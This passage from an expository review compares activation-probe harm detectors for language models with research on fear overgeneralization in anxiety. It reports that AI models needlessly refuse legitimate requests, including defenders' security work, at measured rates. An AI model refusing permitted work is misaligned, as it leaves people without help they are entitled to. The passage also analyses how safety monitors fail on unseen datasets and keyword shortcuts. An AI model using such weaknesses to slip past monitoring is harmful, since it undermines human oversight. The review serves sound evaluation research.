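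For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 in the held-out-dataset test. The probes therefore ranked about one in 11 harmful–safe pairs wrongly, up from about one in 250. For the other three models with both measurements, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench when HarmBench was left out of training, and it raised false alarms on 17.4% of the business emails. On a dataset of instructions planted in the output of software tools, it caught 98.9%, while the corresponding probe for the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A high cross-validation score is a poor guide to how a probe will perform on a new source of data.

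### Recognising the dataset

Six of the 17 datasets in the held-out-dataset test contained only attacks, and five contained only harmless inputs. In cross-validation, a probe could label inputs from these 11 datasets correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, without detecting harm.

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each input came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a single concept. A classifier that used the ordinary activations was right 89.1% of the time.

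To find out whether the harm detector relied on such clues, Fomin compared each feature's weight before and after removing a dataset from training:

retention = lowest value of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 3%. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. By this definition, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. The share depends on the cutoff. For Llama, it was 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

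A feature can have low retention and still be relevant to harm. For example, if only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a probe trained without that dataset would probably give little weight to a feature that responds to exactly those attempts. The feature would then count as a shortcut even though it detects a real attack. This may have happened here, because the password dataset contributed more of the shortcuts than any other dataset Fomin lists.

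### Why shortcuts may not explain the gap

When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell by 0.1 percentage points. It should have risen if the shortcuts caused the poor results on held-out datasets, so Fomin doesn't claim that they did.

One explanation is that other features carry the same information. If a dataset has a distinctive layout, vocabulary and length, a probe can do without any one of them. Cue competition makes this easy to miss, because a redundant feature may have a small weight only while a better predictor is present. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned little about a light when it accompanied a noise that already predicted a shock. If the probe is retrained without the features that had the largest weights, it could rely on the next most predictive ones instead.

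But the gap may have other causes besides shortcuts. Fomin also measured it on five datasets that each contained both harmful and harmless inputs. In four of them, 30% to 50% of the inputs were harmful, so recognising the dataset wouldn't reveal the label. It would have helped only with the fifth, where about 90% were harmful. Accuracy still fell on each dataset when it was left out of training, by 12.5 percentage points on average. A held-out dataset may contain a new kind of attack, or its creators may have defined "harmful" differently.

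The AUROC calculation may also have enlarged the gap. Each held-out dataset has its own probe, but the overall AUROC of 0.912 is based on comparing scores across all of them. Suppose one probe gives its harmful inputs 0.4 and its safe ones 0.1, while another gives 0.9 and 0.6. Both rank their own inputs perfectly, but the combined calculation counts an error whenever it compares one of the first probe's harmful inputs (0.4) with one of the second probe's safe ones (0.6).

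Fomin found that the best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so such shifts probably contributed. They can't be the only cause, because AUROC within a single mixed dataset was as low as 0.655.

### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to make probes depend less on particular datasets. Three weighted datasets or types of attack differently during training, and one balanced harmful and harmless examples. Another trained the probe against a second classifier that predicted which dataset an example came from. Each remedy changed the overall held-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The 0.7-point gain came from removing the shortcut features in Gemma-3-27B.

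Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst result. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identified datasets must also have helped the probe detect attacks. The effects on individual datasets were much larger than the average effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a dataset of attacks in emails and fell by 34.4 points on the dataset of attacks in tool output.

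Cue competition may explain why reweighting existing examples helped so little. In the earlier example with harmful questions and harmless instructions, counting every harmful question ten times would leave sentence form and harm perfectly correlated. Erasing sentence form from the activations would work only if the model represented it separately from harm. The harmless questions solved the problem because they were the first examples that had the question form without the harm.

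## When does caution about danger become overgeneralization?

A person can fear something harmless because it resembles something dangerous, much as a probe can flag a harmless question because its harmful training examples were questions. Psychologists call this overgeneralization when it goes too far. But many false alarms don't prove overgeneralization, because they may be reasonable when the danger is serious.

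The most famous example of overgeneralized fear is one of the weakest pieces of evidence for it. In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner made a loud noise behind a baby they called Albert when he reached for a white rat. Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, recount that Albert later showed fear of similar things, including a rabbit, a fur coat and cotton wool. Watson and Rayner studied only Albert and judged his fear by watching him. Partway through, they also made the noise when the rabbit was present, so he may have learned some of his fear directly rather than generalizing it from the rat.

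### Ten rings and a shock

Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) compared 19 healthy people with 19 people who had panic disorder, which involves repeated sudden attacks of intense fear. They used ten rings that ranged in size from the danger signal to the safe one, a method Kaczkurkin and Lissek later adopted. During learning, a shock followed the danger ring on 9 of its 12 appearances. During the test, a shock followed it on 6 of 12, to stop the fear from fading, and never followed the eight rings in between.

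The researchers grouped those eight rings into four pairs. For each pair they measured how much harder participants blinked at a burst of noise than they did while the safe ring was on the screen. The table gives these differences in standard deviations:

| Ring on the screen | People with panic disorder | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ring | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Nearest pair | 0.80 | 0.78 |
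| Second pair | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Third pair | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Farthest pair | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In healthy people, fear dropped steeply over the first steps away from the danger ring and then levelled off, while in people with panic disorder it declined in nearly a straight line. Lissek and colleagues conclude that fear spread three steps from the danger ring in patients and only one step in healthy people.

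The step counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend on which differences reached statistical significance, and the patients' third step barely did. A direct comparison of the two curves' shapes is better evidence, and it also suggested a difference (p = 0.03), though with only 38 people.

In 2014 the same laboratory repeated the experiment with 22 people who had generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry, and 26 healthy people. In *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Is Associated With Overgeneralization of Classically Conditioned Fear*, Lissek, Kaczkurkin and colleagues report that healthy participants blinked significantly less hard at the nearest pair of rings than at the danger ring, while patients blinked about equally hard at both. Without the ten patients who also had social anxiety disorder, the difference between the groups was no longer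 significant, although the remaining patients' curve had the same straight shape.

### Do other studies find the same thing?

According to *Gradients of fear*, Greenberg and colleagues (2013) didn't find overgeneralization in people with generalized anxiety disorder. The patients differed from healthy people in brain activity but not in ratings or pupil dilation. Neueder, Andreatta and Pauli (2019), in *Contextual Fear Conditioning and Fear Generalization in Individuals With Panic Attacks*, used virtual rooms to test 21 people who had panic attacks and 22 who didn't. The people with panic attacks overgeneralized in the feelings they reported but not in their bodily responses.

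Small studies of generalization can easily miss a real effect. Vanbrabant and colleagues simulated experiments in which a personality trait made generalization gradients moderately flatter. With 38 participants, a standard analysis that split people into high and low scorers detected the effect in only 33% of the simulations, while a better statistical model detected it in 52%.

*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) combines 16 studies, with 439 people who had an anxiety-related disorder or similar symptoms and 428 without either. The anxious groups generalized fear significantly more, and the difference didn't detectably depend on diagnosis or method.

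Among healthy people, an anxious personality is only weakly linked to wider generalization. Across 18 studies with 1,310 participants, the correlation was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.26), which means that differences in anxious personality account for less than 4% of the variation in generalization.

Stegmann and colleagues found no link at all in two samples of healthy people, one of 1,175 and one of 256. They tried five ways of scoring a gradient. One of the simplest, the linear deviation score, is

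(danger + safe)/2 − average response to the stimuli in between

Suppose a person rates the danger signal 9 and the safe signal 1, and rates four stimuli in between 6, 3, 2 and 1. The score is the average rating of the two signals minus the average rating of the four stimuli, or 5 − 3 = 2. If the four ratings fell in a straight line from 9 to 1, their average would be 5 and the score would be 0, which indicates wider generalization.

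None of the five scores was related to anxious traits. But a person's score in the first half of the test predicted their score in the second half only moderately when it was based on ratings, and poorly when it was based on sweating. A measure this unstable can't correlate strongly with anything else. The result doesn't contradict the comparisons with patients, since everyone in these samples was healthy, but it makes the slope of a person's gradient a doubtful way to predict whether they will develop an anxiety disorder.

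Reinhard, Mittermeier and colleagues (2023), in *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders*, tested 39 patients and 40 healthy participants aged 10 to 17. Participants heard a scream after seeing one woman's face but never after seeing another's, and they also saw computer-made blends of the two faces. The patients found every face more upsetting and expected the scream more often than the healthy participants did, but their ratings declined just as steeply from the dangerous face to the safe one. Nearly half of the patients had social anxiety disorder, so the faces themselves may have alarmed them.

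An earlier study by the same group found that healthy children aged 8 to 10 generalized fear more widely than healthy adults, so a wide gradient is not by itself a sign of illness.

### Three causes of a flat gradient

Someone who tenses at a medium-sized ring almost as much as at the dangerous large one may be unable to tell the two apart. Another person might see the difference but still expect a shock. A third might see the difference and think a shock unlikely, but become alarmed at even a small chance of one.

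Lissek and colleagues favoured the third explanation for panic disorder and wrote of lower thresholds. They didn't test whether patients could tell neighbouring rings apart, so their data can't confirm this explanation. Patients rated the risk of the nearest rings as quickly as that of the danger ring, whereas healthy people hesitated over the nearest rings. This would happen if patients confused the rings, or if they saw the difference but were still sure of a shock.

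Researchers can rule out confusion by using stimuli that everyone can distinguish. In *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues*, Norrholm, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014) taught 43 healthy people that a 500 Hz tone came with a blast of air to the throat and a 4,000 Hz tone didn't. The participants later expected the blast significantly less at 250 and 1,000 Hz than at 500 Hz, so they could hear the difference, but their startle reflex was not significantly weaker. A person's startle reflex can apparently generalize further than their expectations, although 43 people may have been too few to reveal a modest drop in startle.

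In a second experiment, the danger tone was 4,000 Hz, and startle did not spread to tones of 2,000 or 8,000 Hz, even though each was again one octave from the danger tone.

Individual responses can also distinguish confusion from a wider expectation of harm. Suppose a person rates the chance of a shock for a medium ring at 50% on average. If they confuse the rings, they might answer 100% on the half of trials when they mistake the ring for the dangerous one, and 0% on the rest. If they recognise the ring as different but think it might still be dangerous, their answers should be more evenly spread. Averaging hides this difference, just as it can hide all-or-nothing bouts of pecking behind a pigeon's smooth gradient.

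*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* reports both patterns. For some participants, failing to tell the stimuli apart was enough to explain the gradient. Others transferred the expectation of harm to stimuli they could distinguish from the danger signal. People with more anxious personalities were more likely to do this, and their extra fear was greatest for the stimuli least like the danger signal, where confusion is least likely.

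Perception can also change during an experiment. *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior* describes a model that uses data on how each person perceives the stimuli from trial to trial. In this model, the same ring can be closer to the danger ring on one trial than on the next. Researchers who assume that its similarity to the danger ring is fixed might mistake these changes for a wider expectation of harm.

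A lower threshold should also cause extra alarm at clearly safe stimuli, and there is plenty of evidence for that. Duits, Cath and colleagues (2015) pooled 44 studies and found that, during learning, anxious patients feared the safe signal more than healthy people did. In the panic disorder experiment, patients gave higher ratings than healthy people even when the screen was blank, averaging 1.81 against 1.28 on the three-point scale.

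But the patients also rated the danger ring as less risky than healthy people did (2.50 against 2.72), which a lower threshold can't explain. The patients seem to have learned more slowly which ring was which, but by the time of the test they separated the danger and safe rings about as well as the healthy group.

Stegmann, Schiele and colleagues (2019), in *Individual differences in human fear generalization*, sorted the sample of 1,175 healthy people into five groups by their ratings. The groups differed most in how strongly people responded overall, and much less in whether their gradients were straight or curved. Overall strength was also the feature most closely related to anxious traits, and it was already visible during learning, before anyone had seen the stimuli in between. So some of what looks like overgeneralization may be a general readiness to respond.

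The cause may differ between people with similar symptoms. Kaczkurkin and Lissek divided their 59 students by how many obsessive-compulsive symptoms they reported and found no difference between the groups' gradients. When they divided them by their tendency to overestimate threats, the high scorers' startle fell less between the danger ring and the nearest pair. This fits a wider expectation of harm, but it was one of several comparisons in a small sample.

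### When false alarms are worth their cost

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that a well-designed defence should raise many false alarms if a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger does a great deal. He calls this the smoke detector principle. People accept a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want one that never misses a fire.

The cut-off follows from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability of harm, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed danger. Raising the alarm costs C_false if there is no danger, which has a probability of 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_false. Staying quiet has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

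p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for raising the alarm is a danger probability of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Someone who raised the alarm 100 times at exactly this probability would be wrong about 99 times and still do no worse, on average, than someone who stayed quiet.

The rule also implies that learners should generalize more widely from more serious dangers. Suppose the probability of harm falls with distance from the danger signal as exp(−0.1d), the curve Shepard derived. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the learner should raise the alarm when the probability of harm is above 10%, which it is up to a distance of 23. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1% and the range doubles to 46, although the learner's estimate of the probability at each distance hasn't changed.

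Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) gave one group of volunteers a more intense unpleasant stimulus than they gave a second group. Both groups learned the original danger equally well, but the first group sweated in response to a much wider range of stimuli. These volunteers may have needed less evidence of danger to react because missing a real threat would have been worse for them. It's also possible that the more intense stimulus made them expect harm from more things. Sweating alone can't distinguish these explanations.

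False alarms are justified only while they do little harm. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015), in *Fear Generalization and Anxiety*, describe fear as a useful defence that becomes a burden on daily life when it extends to harmless situations. For example, a person who has a panic attack in one shopping mall and then avoids every mall misses errands and time with friends.

By this standard, caution becomes overgeneralization when a person raises the alarm at a probability of harm below the cut-off that the real consequences justify, or when they overestimate the probability and wrongly place it above the cut-off. The ring experiments did not measure those consequences. In these experiments, "overgeneralizing" means that patients responded to a wider range of rings than healthy people, whose own cut-off may not have been ideal.

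### Rare dangers

The probability in the cost rule must reflect how common the danger is. In the test phase of the panic disorder experiment, a shock followed 6 of the 72 rings, or one in 12. Many dangers outside the laboratory are far rarer.

Take the earlier example of a chatbot that gets about one harmful request in 10,000, with a detector whose false-alarm rate is 1%. A million requests, 100 of them harmful, then produce 9,999 false alarms. If the detector catches 95 of the harmful ones, the share of alarms that are real is

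95/(95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

so fewer than one alarm in 100 points to a harmful request.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 99, the 100 misses without a detector total 9,900 units. With the detector, the 9,999 false alarms and five remaining misses total 10,494, so the operator would be slightly better off without it. The cut-off rule gives the same answer, since 0.94% of alarms are real, just below the 1% cut-off.

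If one request in 1,000 were harmful instead, about 9% of the alarms would be real, and the same detector would reduce the total loss from 99,000 to 14,940. An operator who tested it on requests that were half harmful would see almost no sign of the problem, because about 99% of the alarms would be real.

### A low threshold or a flat gradient?

A low threshold reflects a choice to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers, whereas a flat gradient means the learner doesn't separate dangerous stimuli from safe ones well. Both cause false alarms, and they can look alike if an experimenter counts alarms at only one stimulus.

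Suppose a learner gives each stimulus a score that varies at random from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and raises the alarm when the score exceeds its threshold. For a learner with a steep gradient, the average score falls from 4 at the danger signal to 0 at the safe signal, in four equal steps. For a learner with a flat gradient, it falls only from 4 to 2. The table shows how often each learner raises the alarm:

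| Learner | Danger signal | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away | Safe signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep gradient, threshold 3 | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Steep gradient, threshold 2 | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Flat gradient, threshold 3 | 84% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 16% |

The second and third learners both raise the alarm half of the time at a signal two steps from the danger signal. The second learner's caution reduces its misses of the danger signal to 2%, compared with 16% for the first learner. The third misses the danger signal as often as the first does and raises far more false alarms at the safe signal.

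AUROC can distinguish caution from overgeneralization because it doesn't depend on the threshold. When the danger signal is compared with the stimulus two steps away, AUROC is 0.92 for both learners with steep generalization gradients and 0.76 for the learner with a flat one.

If the false alarms do too much harm, raising the second learner's threshold from 2 to 3 turns it into the first learner. Raising the flat learner's threshold from 3 to 4 also reduces its alarms two steps from the danger signal, from 50% to 16%, but its detection rate at the signal itself falls from 84% to 50%. To reduce false alarms without missing more dangers, the flat learner would have to learn to tell the stimuli apart.

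## Can a detector separate dangerous and safe requests on the same topic?

A security analyst may ask a chatbot to explain how a malicious program works, and a criminal may ask it to adapt the same program for a new victim. The requests share a topic and most of their technical vocabulary, but only the criminal's should raise an alarm. If a detector blocks both, its threshold may be too low, or it may be unable to distinguish them. Researchers can find out which by testing the detector on matched pairs of such requests.

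### Schwarz's 450 pairs

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 450 matched pairs of requests. Language models drafted them, and Schwarz reviewed every pair to check that one request asked for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work on the same topic. The main test used 70 of the pairs, seven in each of ten categories. Schwarz first reviewed these 70 without knowing which request was meant to be harmful.

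The probes' training data had no pairs of dangerous and safe requests on the same topic. Schwarz fitted a mean-difference probe for each of five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Schwarz reduced each request to one list of activations by keeping each activation's highest value over the first 64 tokens.

Schwarz used another 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the same collections to choose the layer and threshold. The threshold was the fifth percentile of the harmful scores, so that the probe would catch about 95% of similar harmful requests. The probe and threshold did not change after that.

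The broad test compared 320 other AdvBench requests with 250 safe prompts from XSTest. The table shows the AUROC on that test, followed by the results on the 70 matched pairs:

| Language model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
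| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. On the other 380 pairs, they caught 84–100% of harmful requests and blocked 47–100% of harmless ones.

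### Why the right order isn't enough

The harmful request usually scored higher than the safe request paired with it, but AUROC was much lower than on the broad test. These results are compatible because AUROC also compares requests from different pairs.

Suppose a probe uses two activations. The first measures how dangerous the topic is, and the second is 1 if the request asks for a harmful action and 0 if it doesn't. The average harmful training request is (3, 1) and the average harmless one is (0, 0), so the mean-difference weights are (3, 1). These averages score 10 and 0, and the operator sets the threshold halfway between them, at 5.

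A harmful request about malware has activations (3, 1) and scores 10, while a harmless one has activations (3, 0) and scores 9. On a milder topic, a harmful request has activations (2, 1) and scores 7, while a harmless one has activations (2, 0) and scores 6. The harmful request scores higher within each topic, but the harmless malware request outscores the harmful request on the milder topic, so AUROC across the four requests is only 0.75.

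All four scores are above 5, so the probe blocks everything. Raising the threshold to 8 would let the milder harmful request through and still block the harmless malware request. No threshold can separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones, because topic affects the score more than the requested action does.

Schwarz tested whether a better threshold would help by choosing one on some of the matched pairs and applying it to the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The original thresholds were therefore badly placed for these requests, but the probes also had trouble distinguishing the dangerous requests from the safe ones.

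Length, as well as topic, may explain why the harmless requests scored so high. The requests in the 70 pairs were 20 to 38 words long, whereas each XSTest prompt is a single question, often of fewer than ten words. Adding words to the end of a request can raise an activation's highest value but can't lower it. If a probe's weights mostly turn higher values into higher scores, longer requests will score higher whatever their topic. Testing equally long requests about gardening or cookery would show how much of the rise comes from length.

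### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same 200 requests: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. Schwarz set a separate threshold for each using the same fifth-percentile rule. The classifiers blocked 0–21% of the harmless requests in the 70 pairs, but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

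For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the mean-difference probe caught all 70 harmful requests but also blocked 69 harmless ones. Logistic regression blocked only 5 harmless requests but caught only 37 harmful ones. The better choice depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms, but neither probe can both stop most harmful requests and let most legitimate work through.

The misses probably occurred because the harmful requests in the pairs didn't resemble AdvBench closely enough. Each threshold was just below the scores of typical AdvBench requests. A classifier that had learned features specific to AdvBench, such as its wording, would give lower scores to harmful requests from other sources.

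Logistic regression ranked the requests better than the mean-difference probes did, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89. When Schwarz chose its thresholds on matched pairs, its average error fell to 16–19% for four of the five language models and 30% for the fifth. Much of its earlier error therefore came from poorly placed thresholds.

### What training on matched pairs recovers

For three of the language models, Schwarz trained classifiers directly on matched pairs and tested them on pairs left out of training. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Classifiers trained on the main 70 pairs reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs.

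The earlier example shows why this training helps. The average harmful request in the two pairs is (2.5, 1) and the average harmless one is (2.5, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives weights of (0, 1), so topic cancels out and the score depends only on the requested action. In the original training data, a dangerous topic and a harmful action always appeared together, so the probe could not learn to separate them from that data.

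So a simple classifier can use the activations to tell the paired requests apart. Like Fomin's results, this counts against Wang and colleagues' view that superficial learning is inherent to probing.

It's less clear what that information is. Schwarz also trained classifiers on matched pairs without activations. One used the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, and another used short sequences of characters. Both reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on the 70 pairs. In a secondary analysis, adding activations to text features did not detectably improve performance.

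Word-based classifiers can tell the two requests in a pair apart because the labels describe what each request asks for, and that has to appear in the text. If the model that wrote the pairs often marked legitimate requests with words like "audit" or "review", a classifier could learn those words without representing harm. The words that separate the pairs also differ from those that separate AdvBench from Alpaca. Word-based classifiers trained on those two collections scored only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, barely better than guessing.

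A probe trained on matched pairs might therefore have learned what a harmful action is, or only how one language model tends to phrase legitimate work. Its success on the other sets of pairs makes it less likely that the probe relied on a quirk of the 70 pairs. But language models also drafted those other sets, and Schwarz reviewed them by the same rules, so they may contain similar phrasing. Pairs written by working chemists and security analysts would be a stronger test.

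A further experiment with Qwen 2.5 32B suggests that the model itself can distinguish the requests. Schwarz showed it 151 pairs of requests, each in both orders, and asked which request would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly in 295 of 302 trials, or 98%. The probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca gave the harmful request the higher score in 132 of the 151 pairs, or 87%. The model had the easier task, because it could compare the requests directly.

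### A broader set of examples

A probe can also improve without training on the test pairs. Schwarz fitted another probe on 3,008 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, none of them taken from the matched pairs. This probe also starts from the difference between the two averages, but it adjusts for how the activations vary together. It gives less weight to activations that vary widely among requests of the same class.

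With thresholds set in advance on other requests, this probe caught 94–97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 16–26% of the harmless ones. On the remaining pairs, it caught 81–91% and blocked 5–14%. These are the study's best results for a probe trained without matched pairs, but they may be somewhat optimistic because Schwarz chose this method for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the matched pairs well. The improvement can't be credited to the broader examples alone, because the layer and the way of combining tokens changed along with the data.

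All of these results depend on one person's labels. As a check, Schwarz had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol label all 900 requests, and its labels matched the person's on 94%. Removing the pairs with conflicting labels barely changed the results. But the model rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form in only 72% of its comparisons, so the pairs were matched more closely on topic than on form.

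The requests were also short, in English, and made without any earlier conversation. Other developers had altered two of the five language models to stop them refusing. Some of what makes work legitimate, such as an analyst's permission to examine a system, isn't in the text of a request. Schwarz suggests that operators check permission separately instead of expecting a probe to infer it.

### XSTest's alarming words

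The same probes that blocked most of the harmless paired requests blocked almost none of the safe prompts in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test that looks similar. It has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, with 25 of each of ten types. One type uses a word with a second, harmless meaning, such as asking where to buy a can of coke. Another puts a violent act in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in the game Minecraft. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts, which the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible.

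Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to test whether chatbots refuse too often. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. It refused 24 of the 25 that described a violent act in a safe setting. The researchers concluded that such models were overly sensitive to certain words.

Wang and colleagues report that probes falsely flag 40–80% of the safe prompts, while Schwarz reports 0–1.2% for mean-difference probes. Differences in thresholds and training data can probably explain much of this gap.

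Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, which puts its boundary midway between the closest harmful and harmless training examples. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores, just below the bulk of them. Suppose harmful training requests score between 8 and 10 and harmless ones between 0 and 2. The first rule puts the threshold at 5, and the second puts it slightly above 8. A safe prompt with an alarming word might score 6, so it would be flagged under the first rule but not the second.

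Sentence form could widen the gap. Every XSTest prompt is a question. Schwarz took harmful examples only from AdvBench, which seems to consist largely of instructions, so a probe that had partly learned sentence form would tend to score questions as safe. Wang and colleagues used several harmful collections, at least one of which appears to consist of questions, and such a probe trained on that collection would tend to score XSTest's questions as harmful. This explanation remains untested because Wang and colleagues report only the overall range of false-alarm rates, not the rate for each training set.

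How often a detector blocks safe prompts depends heavily on its method. Another detector in Schwarz's study reads activations while the model writes its answer, and raises an alarm if they are closer to stored harmful examples than to stored harmless ones. With three of the same language models, it blocked 63–70% of the same 250 safe prompts. The XSTest result therefore applies to a particular detector and threshold, and doesn't show whether activations in general can be used to distinguish alarming words from harmful requests.

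A low false-alarm rate on XSTest isn't good evidence that a detector can separate dangerous and safe requests either. The word-based and character-based classifiers that Schwarz trained on AdvBench and Alpaca blocked only 4.8% and 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, yet they could barely rank the matched pairs correctly. They also scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, where XSTest supplied all the safe examples. That test was probably easy for reasons unrelated to harm, so some of the drop from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.86 may be due to inflated scores on the broad test.

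### Probes that react to a few technical terms

Single words can also mislead streaming probes, which read text as it arrives. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied these probes, focusing on biological and chemical weapons, where scientists and attackers use many of the same terms.

The problem begins with the labels, which mark a whole conversation as harmful or harmless, while the probe has to score every token. Earlier training methods gave most weight to the highest token scores when combining them. If the name of a pathogen appears in most of the harmful conversations, the probe can fit their labels by giving that name a high score and ignoring the rest of the text.

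An earlier streaming probe wrongly classified a novelist's request as harmful. The novelist wanted names for fictional diseases and asked whether "Neo-Ebola" sounded too derivative. The researchers note that the probe's training data already contained a substantial amount of harmless scientific text. Safe examples from the same field may therefore not be enough if the training method lets a few words determine the score.

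To measure the problem, He and colleagues combined 64 alarming biological terms with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about a word's origin. A language model wrote the prompts, and another rated how suspicious each one seemed. The researchers kept the 448 with the lowest rating. Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. A language model they had trained as a classifier also did worse, so reliance on keywords isn't limited to small probes.

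Their remedy is to average the probe's scores over windows of 16 consecutive tokens during training, then take the mean of the eight highest averages. They also add a penalty for uneven scores within a harmless conversation, which discourages isolated spikes.

For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average AUROC on the biology tests from 0.974 to 0.982. On the keyword prompts, AUROC rose by 1.5 percentage points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen3 8B.

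The gain on keywords may be limited because the windows overlap, so one token can belong to 16 of them. If a token scores 32 points above its neighbours, it raises the average of all 16 windows by 2 points, and the eight highest windows could all contain it. Requiring eight windows to score high therefore doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. The penalty for uneven scores helps only indirectly.

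The new probe still makes mistakes when technical terms appear throughout a harmless conversation. He and colleagues report that it performs worse on long discussions between experts, where many windows of text score high for legitimate reasons. Most of the probes they tested also raised false alarms when players asked for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

### Needless refusals in deployed systems

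Chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests are also harm detectors, and they still refuse many safe requests that look dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured refusals by six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused only 0.4–2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, far fewer than Llama 2 had in 2023, but they refused 15.2–45.2% of those in FalseReject, another collection of safe prompts that look dangerous.

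A deployed system may also have a separate classifier that blocks requests before the chatbot answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult collection of the same kind, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Counting only the model's refusals would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the unanswered prompts.

These collections deliberately contain prompts that look dangerous, so their refusal rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. A low refusal rate also doesn't make a system good, since a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, therefore also includes 15 requests that every model should refuse. None of the 15 mentions a defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose.

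Requests from people doing real work give a more direct measure of wrongful refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which participants defended computer systems. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for a model whose developer emphasised safety, and 6.6% for an open-source model.

The models refused 30.5% of conversations containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The paper treats this vocabulary as the main predictor of refusal and suggests that the models were matching keywords. But the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so if these two groups cover all the conversations, only about 5% contained such terms. Those conversations would account for roughly 38 of the 291 refusals, and the other 250 or so would have come from conversations without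 those words. Making the models less sensitive to that vocabulary would therefore not prevent most of the needless refusals.

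## Does a detector recognise kinds of harm missing from its training?

A detector trained on requests about weapons and drugs can flag a request about fraud only if it has learned something that all three topics share. Prey animals face a similar problem when they meet an unfamiliar species of predator, and experimenters can control which species an animal has met before.

### Fish that know one predator

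Young lemon damselfish arrive on coral reefs without knowing what their predators smell like, and predators kill about 60% of new arrivals within two days. Mitchell, Chivers and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to distinguish between predators and non-predators*, taught damselfish to fear one predator, the moon wrasse. They released its odour into a tank along with chemicals from the skin of injured damselfish, which alarm other damselfish without any learning. Control fish got the same odour with salt water in place of the skin chemicals. The next day, the researchers released a test odour and counted bites at food, because frightened fish feed less.

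The first experiment used 210 damselfish and six species. The predators had eaten fish and the non-predators had eaten squid:

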